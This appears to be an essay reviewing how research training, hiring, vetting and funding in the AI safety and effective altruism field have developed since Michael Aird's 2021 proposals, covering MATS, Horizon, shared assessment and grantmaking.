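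The number of jobs is harder to establish. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the field had about 600 technical researchers and about 500 people in non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy. The non-technical group was spread over 49 organisations and growing by roughly 30% a year. The total of about 1,100 was up from 400 in 2022, an average increase of some 230 jobs a year. Even if the field now added jobs at twice that rate, it would create fewer than one for every four people finishing a research fellowship in 2026.

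The comparison exaggerates the gap. The count covers organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations or that its author could identify. One reader who had worked at a listed university centre said the figure for that centre was far too low, while another warned that the count could be too high for institutes where only some staff work on the relevant risks. The count also leaves out vacancies that arise when people leave. Many fellows are students with degrees to finish, and some complete more than one fellowship in a year.

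The size of the field is uncertain. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now have full-time AI safety roles, which would be almost the entire field as counted in 2025. Either the field is much larger than that count suggests, or BlueDot uses a broader definition of an AI safety role. Still, the low acceptance rates and the number of fellows both suggest that training has expanded faster than employment.

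The shortage of supervision has also shifted to a later stage, when fellows look for jobs. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that by the end of the programme, fellows saw a lack of mentoring as much less of an obstacle to their careers and a lack of funding as more of one. More than 60% still saw their publication record as an obstacle. Three months of mentoring makes someone a better applicant, but it does not give employers more supervisors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* explains that employers have too few experienced researchers to supervise newcomers, so they look for people who can work independently from the start.

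### Would the fellows have found these jobs anyway?

Programmes usually report what share of their alumni now work in the field. MATS's current website reports 75% for participants who took part before 2026. A few months earlier, it reported 80% for those who had finished before 2025. If the two figures use the same definition, the rate among the 2025 fellows must be below 75%, perhaps because some are still looking for work or have returned to their studies. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* reports that over 80% of its first cohort work full-time in AI safety. For Anthropic's programme, the unofficial summary *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* says that more than 40% of the first cohort joined the company.

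In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay, who studies career paths in AI safety, collected the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and estimated that about 80% were still working in the field. He called the estimate preliminary. He had classified people's work using AI tools and his own judgement, without a formal definition of AI safety work. He had also included only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who have left the field are less likely to do. MATS found a similar problem in its alumni survey, which engaged and successful people are more likely to answer, and advised treating the results as an upper bound.

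Clay also found that 11% of the alumni later did another fellowship, which he thought inefficient. The rate was 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA. One reader thought doing a second fellowship was reasonable, since some people need three months to change careers and others need six.

Even a perfect count would not show what the programmes achieved, because selective programmes choose people who were likely to succeed anyway. The comparison with similar people that Aird proposed in 2021 was meant to address this, but no published study of MATS or its contemporaries appears to have made it. Aird also pointed to a review of the Future of Humanity Institute's 2020 summer fellowship as one attempt to assess a programme's impact. Clay said the programmes' effect on careers was the question he most wanted to answer, but that he didn't know how.

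MATS came closest to measuring its own effect. Its 2024 survey asked former fellows whether the programme had sped up what they later achieved, for instance by more than six months. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* drew on responses from 72 people, 46% of those who had attended the first four programmes. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* interprets the results as a sign that MATS made a significant difference. They are better evidence than an employment rate because they at least address what would have happened without MATS. But respondents had to guess at this, and grateful alumni may be more likely both to respond and to credit the programme.

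A better test, close to the one Aird proposed, could compare the careers of accepted and waitlisted MATS applicants over the next few years. In summer 2026 MATS made offers to 126 applicants and put 63 others on a waiting list after at least one stream had ranked them. The waitlisted applicants resemble those who received offers more closely than any other group does, although the investigator would have to allow for mentors' preferences and for waitlisted people who later joined MATS or another fellowship. If most of the waitlisted applicants were working in AI safety by 2028, MATS could claim much less credit for its alumni's jobs.

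The cost of each additional researcher depends on how many fellows' careers MATS changes. Each fellow in the January 2027 cohort receives $19,200 and computing time worth $24,000, or $43,200 before housing, food and staff. If MATS changed every fellow's career, each additional researcher would also cost $43,200. If it changed one career in four, the cost would be about $173,000. Anthropic's terms come to roughly $125,000 a fellow over four months. MATS could perhaps spend less on stipends, since 30% of the alumni in its survey said they would have taken part without one, but it would then lose some of the people who need the money.

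Averages may also be the wrong measure. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* says that the best one to five fellows might account for most of a cohort's impact. If so, a programme that placed half its fellows in jobs could achieve far more than one that placed 80%.

### Too many researchers?

Clay has also argued that the field trains the wrong mix of people. In 2025 he counted more than twenty full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who did not want to do research. Yet most of the leaders he spoke to thought it was more important to recruit for other roles. He was concerned that the field selects people for research ability and then employs them in policy, advocacy or management, where they may be less exceptional. Someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship might be outstanding in government, but never try it because research looks like the only way into the field.

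Clay's example was a management job for which employers would prefer a MATS graduate who had become a research manager to an experienced manager from the technology industry. A reader who had done a lot of hiring said they would make the same choice, arguing that an organisation can teach a researcher to manage but can't easily give a manager the technical understanding needed to set priorities. The reader did not think employers placed much weight on proof of commitment to the cause. But the reader admitted that a familiar name like MATS helps, and that an employer who didn't recognise what made an applicant stand out could have missed two or three of the reader's own good hires. The argument about technical understanding answers Clay's example better than it answers his general argument, because many jobs in advocacy, communications and operations require less technical judgement.

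Later evidence supports Aird on the imbalance between people who want research training and people able to provide it. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that about 2,000 research fellows will train in 2026, compared with about 300 people in programmes for other roles. It also reports that one round of the fellowship at IAPS, the think tank Aird co-founded, attracted thousands of applicants, while only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it.

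Openings for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants too, as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out, but few applicants know the field well enough. Research fellowships are one of the main ways to gain that knowledge, which is partly why employers keep hiring from them. In response, MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders, Astra has a similar one, and the Generator Residency, new in 2026, trains generalists. Research managers are among the people in shortest supply, and they don't need to be outstanding researchers. Training more of them would let organisations employ more of the researchers that the fellowships already produce.

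## Vetting, funding, outside training and research tools since 2021

Training programmes and research organisations need many hours from senior researchers. Several of Aird's other proposals seemed likely to need fewer. A database could provide research questions, universities and think tanks could train people, one shared assessment could replace several, and software could do some of a research assistant's work.

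### A database of research questions

Aird's seventh proposal was a central, user-editable database to help people choose and carry out research projects. He planned to explain it in the sixth post, which never appeared. In the introduction, he had said he would describe one option in detail, almost certainly this one, hoping that someone would either build it or give a good argument against it.

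On 3 June 2021, six days after Aird published his list, the forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere wrote to an unnamed person who had proposed such a database. In *Negative thoughts on a proposal for a database of project ideas* (NegativeNuno, 2021), he gave the project a 70% chance of failing, a number he admitted making up in under fifteen minutes. He also said he would be fairly surprised if people spent more time working on the listed projects than the proposer spent compiling the list.

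Sempere had tried something similar. He recruited about ten volunteers before collecting projects and estimating their impact, which avoided the mistake of building a list with no one to use it. All the volunteers still dropped out, including one who was probably going to write her master's thesis on the project he gave her. The comparison is loose because his projects were mostly small tasks rather than research.

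He advised the author to start with a short spreadsheet for an existing group, such as a local EA group, whose members had firmly promised a certain number of hours. The projects would then only have to be better than what the members would otherwise have done. He conceded that a central list might attract enough users if it were publicized, since he had never tried publicizing one. Shlegeris was pessimistic for a related reason. Replying to MichaelA's list, he argued that a database mostly helps people with very little supervision, and that finding them mentors would make it much less necessary.

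Aird came to a similar view. He had already compiled a directory of open research questions, but when he later reviewed it, he knew of nobody who had definitely chosen a project from it and finished it. The directory had influenced two well-received collections of questions, one of them by 80,000 Hours, but he saw no clear sign that those had had much effect either. He dropped his plan to publish the database proposal and stopped strongly encouraging others to work on it. Instead he concentrated on mentoring through training programmes, the growth of research organisations, and advice on research and management. Some readers may have used the directory without telling him, but he had spent a lot of time advising junior researchers and would probably have heard of some successes if there had been many.

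Effective Thesis, which coaches students on thesis topics, asked for money on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, and received no bids. Its director at the time, Joel Naoki Christoph, explained that a lack of funds had forced it to shrink from the equivalent of 5.5 full-time staff to 1.75. It still put four databases online. Christoph reported 70,000 to 90,000 website visitors a year and more than 2,000 students coached, but these figures cover the whole organisation, so they don't show whether anyone finished a project from a database.

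The current version, in Effective Thesis' *Resource Library*, is a prototype that staff compiled partly with the AI model Claude. A generator beside it, also built with Claude, produces new research questions in a minute or two. The organisation asks users whether the tools helped, to decide how much more to invest in them. It also invites anyone who likes a question to apply for its fellowship, its thesis programme or individual advice. This use of a database is more modest than the one Aird had in mind, but probably better, because a student who picks a question can then get help with it.

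### Training outside the movement

In his September 2021 post, MichaelA argued that more people in effective altruism should get their research training outside the movement. He said he had little first-hand knowledge of PhDs, think tanks or government, but thought outside training was among the five to ten most important remedies. Universities, governments and companies have trained people for far longer than EA organisations, and often have more money. They also far outnumber EA organisations, so the best professor in a field is rarely an effective altruist. Employers outside the movement recognise their qualifications, and their staff do the teaching, which saves senior EA researchers time.

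The drawbacks are largest for PhDs. Few supervisors are experts on the questions effective altruists care about most, partly because papers on those questions are hard to publish in leading journals. PhD students often have to commit to a narrow topic for several years. Even a mostly finished PhD is worth much less to an employer than a completed one, so someone who starts a PhD to test their fit for research loses a lot by quitting. Aird believed that some people hiring for EA research jobs would learn more from a good Forum post than from a PhD on an unrelated subject. He also mentioned value drift, here the risk that years away from the movement will change a student's goals.

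To make PhDs more useful, Aird wanted someone to list supervisors who worked on priority topics or would let students do so. That person would survey effective altruists who had done PhDs or worked in universities, and could finish a first version in a few days. Aird knew of one person who might do it. He thought the list should probably not be fully public, so it could exist without outsiders knowing.

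His other example was paying for effective altruists to work at prestigious think tanks under excellent researchers. He had heard that some think tanks would accept money for a particular person to study a particular topic, and he thought think tanks allowed more freedom than universities because their reports don't have to pass peer review.

A Forum user called Locke_USA liked the model but disagreed about how much freedom researchers would have. Locke_USA said think tanks want work that looks relevant to policy, and few would be interested in speculative research about the long-run future. The user guessed that more than 75% of EA researchers, including many who called themselves interested in policy, would struggle with such limits. Locke_USA also warned that good think tanks worry about appearing "bought", so although they welcome free labour, many would refuse a researcher who arrived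 with a funder's instructions on what to write. The user suggested joining a think tank already working on the topic, and did not know whether anyone had checked that the model could work outside the United States.

The Horizon Fellowship avoids much of this problem. It places people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in Washington. According to the call for its 2027 cohort, in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), fellows take a part-time course on how government works from January to March, then approach the hosts that interest them and usually get several offers. Horizon pays them, with a base salary of $130,000 for a standard fellow, but the host directs and supervises all their work. The funder therefore chooses the person and leaves the topic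 to the host, whereas under Aird's scheme the funder might have chosen both.

Horizon finds a host for nearly every fellow, but this is weak evidence of demand because hosts get a full-time employee without paying the salary. Better evidence is that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy and government jobs, where their employers pay them. Founders Pledge's undated assessment, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, put the share of fellows who had stayed in policy or public service at 100%, presumably when fewer had finished. Many applicants already wanted policy careers, so Horizon can't take credit for all of these jobs. But it doesn't require policy experience and has helped engineers, doctors and historians change careers, so it probably made a difference for some of them.

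In 2025 Horizon Institute for Public Service reported that the programme had more than 85 fellows and alumni, and a year later the number was over 100. Horizon has also added a part-time online programme for people hoping to enter AI policy, with mentors who include its own fellows and alumni. According to *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, Horizon's advertisement for someone to run the online programme, the second cohort had 45 participants, and Horizon wanted to serve 100 to 150 a year. Participants can receive career grants of up to $100,000. In *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, Horizon announced an accelerated route into federal offices for experienced people, citing an urgent shortage of staff who understand AI security.

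Other programmes do similar work. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists fifteen technologists who joined congressional offices in 2026, the programme's sixteenth cohort. IAPS, the think tank Aird co-founded, runs a three-month fellowship in Washington or online. Opportunities for Youth (2026) describes it as open to everyone from undergraduates to senior experts. Fellows work on their own policy projects with a mentor, so the fellowship still depends on the field's scarce supervisors.

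Horizon's arrangement only partly addresses Locke_USA's second warning, because critics object to who pays the fellows even when the host decides what they do. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023) repeated the critics' fear that these fellows would draw Congress's attention to long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict AI companies sooner.

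The Washington Examiner's later article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* traced Horizon's first $2.9 million to Open Philanthropy and another $11.8 million in 2023 to Good Ventures, a foundation run by the same donors. It noted that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced a bill giving American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called such placements a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and doesn't screen fellows for their views. Nine of its congressional fellows had worked for Republicans and six for Democrats.

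None of this shows that a funder told a fellow what to do, but the conflict Stretton described does not require that. A donor can influence policy by choosing which kinds of expert Congress gets for free. The effect may be large because Congress has so few experts of its own. The same shortage makes placements valuable to fellows and useful to offices, but also worrying to critics. In October 2026 Veronica Irwin, writing in the AI publication *Transformer*, found that no member of the House appeared to employ anyone to work only on AI, though Representative Nate Moran was about to become the first to do so.

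None of these fellowships can be traced to Aird's post, and Open Philanthropy already had a technology policy fellowship in 2021. Still, the fellowships support his argument that outside institutions can train people without taking up the time of the movement's mentors.

### One assessment for many employers

Triplebyte was a company that tested programmers and recommended the good ones to employers. Peter Hurford, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, suggested to Aird that effective altruism could have a similar service for researchers, which would assess many newcomers and recommend the most promising to organisations and grantmakers. Aird thought it could remove most of the vetting shortage if it was efficient and employers trusted it. He also proposed a simpler version. An organisation that turned down a good candidate would refer them to another organisation, with enough information for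 the candidate to skip part of its selection process.

Shlegeris, who had designed a noticeable part of Triplebyte's interview and given it hundreds of times, liked the idea. One Forum reader was more doubtful, because effective altruism had perhaps 75 organisations, many of them looking for unusual expertise, while the United States had almost four million programmers, whose employers had spent decades working out what they needed. A former Triplebyte interviewer replied that the service would not have to assess people better than the organisations did. Most of Triplebyte's clients still gave its candidates their usual full interview, but it saved their engineers the time they would have spent on weak applicants. Aird found the reader's analysis convincing and said he would be quite surprised if several organisations were using such a service within ten years.

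A shared assessment also has to be reliable. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* argues that it is hard to judge whether someone will do a job well, and harder still to judge whether a newcomer could become a great AI safety researcher. Someone who does badly in one role may do well in a seemingly similar one. If every organisation relied on the same assessment, one mistake could shut a good candidate out everywhere, whereas a candidate misjudged by one organisation can try another when each makes its own assessment.

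One way to check a shared assessment is to have two people rate the same candidates and see how often they agree. The Unjournal's *Unjournal data update* explains the method for research papers, which the organisation pays experts to evaluate in public. The usual statistic removes the agreement that would arise by chance:

agreement beyond chance = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_a is the share of cases in which the assessors agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance. Suppose two assessors agree about 70% of candidates but would agree about 50% by chance. The result is 0.20 / 0.50, or 0.4, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Even a high value would not prove that the assessors were right, because they might share a prejudice. Low agreement would be more informative, since employers have little reason to trust a service's verdict on a candidate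 when its own assessors disagree.

Shared vetting has spread mainly within programmes. MATS now screens applicants centrally for all its mentors, and Horizon assesses fellows once before dozens of possible hosts consider them. Unlike Triplebyte, both also pay the people they select, so a mentor or host risks little by accepting their judgement. An employer hiring for a permanent job risks much more, and MATS's applications predicted mentors' later ratings poorly. This may be why employers look at which fellowships an applicant has completed but still run their own tests.

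### Money or grantmakers' time?

Aird tried grantmaking himself in 2021, as a guest manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) lists ten grants that he evaluated, worth about $677,000 of the $1.7 million the fund awarded in that period. Two went to Metaculus, a forecasting site. He was also working with Metaculus on a tournament, so he did not vote on its main application. The largest single grant, $239,200, went to Effective Thesis for three full-time salaries and other costs. Aird called its work so far decent but not amazing, and said he would recommend more money only if it made good progress. For most of the grants, he wrote down forecasts before deciding so that he could check his judgement later. This was a small trial of his ninth remedy.

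The managers were short of time and had cut back their public explanations to save it, but they denied that vetting was the movement's main constraint. They had accepted 71% of the applications they considered seriously, and thought that more applications for excellent projects would help more than extra hours spent on the applications they had. They suspected that they should use any spare hour to find projects and encourage people to apply. This still supports Aird's third remedy, because he defined grantmaking capacity to include creating opportunities as well as judging them.

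The same fund was running out of money. It expected to award more than $5 million in 2021 but had received only $1.4 million in donations by November, and it hoped that large donors such as Open Philanthropy would cover the difference. So even when the movement had more money than it could easily spend, one of its main sources of small grants depended on a few rich donors. The movement lost one of its richest donors when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

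By January 2024 the fund was short of money again. Barnes, Linch and calebp (2024), in *EA Infrastructure Fund Ask Us Anything (January 2024)*, wrote that many great projects were getting too little money or none. The collapse of FTX can't be the whole explanation, since the fund had a gap of more than $3 million a year before the collapse. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, said the managers had recently moved towards projects they felt more confident about, mostly because money was tight. He also said that applicants from inside the movement, or with obvious credentials, often took much less time to evaluate. Shortages of money and time therefore both favour people the funder already knows over newcomers.

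The former EA Hotel, Aird's main example of a place where people could live cheaply while trying out research, had by then failed to get any money from the fund. Parikh would not discuss individual applicants, but he said he would like to support a residential project that was near an existing centre of the movement, took people with good alternatives elsewhere, and had a record of sending residents on to important jobs. Shlegeris had objected to the hotel in 2021 on grounds similar to the first two conditions.

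The fund had no system for judging how its grants had turned out, though grantees filled in a short form after six months and managers looked at past results when someone applied again. Tom Barnes, another manager, called the lack of proper evaluation a problem. Without such evaluation, the fund could not tell whether an extra dollar or an extra hour of its managers' time would have achieved more.

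Judging by the sums that MATS, Anthropic and Horizon offer their participants, money is available in AI safety in 2026 for newcomers whom a programme has selected. Independent researchers without a mentor or a known programme behind them are harder for grantmakers to assess, and the grantmakers' time and confidence may still matter more for them than the size of the budget.

### Software as a research assistant

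Aird's eighth remedy was to use Elicit or a similar tool. Elicit applied language models to research tasks such as finding papers and extracting their results. Aird left the details for his sixth post. Shlegeris reasoned that a tool that good would be a great commercial success and that he would hear people raving about it. Ought, the non-profit that built Elicit, turned it into a separate company in 2023, and it now sells subscriptions. General-purpose models have since taken on much more of the work, including some that Aird expected human newcomers to do. They can also suggest research questions. Effective Thesis has a generator that does this, but it advises students to treat the results as a starting point and refine them using their own judgement.

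Judgement matters just as much when a model does a well-defined piece of analysis that a supervisor might once have given to a junior researcher, because someone still has to decide whether the answer is good and what matters in it. This fits Kidd's 2023 argument that people who can direct research are scarcer than people who can carry it out. Aird suggested that newcomers could get more mentoring if senior researchers handed over tasks they wanted done anyway. That idea is weaker now that senior researchers can give many of those tasks to a model, since they have less to gain from taking on an assistant. But junior researchers have often learned judgement by doing such tasks and being corrected, so training programmes may have to keep assigning work that a model could do faster.
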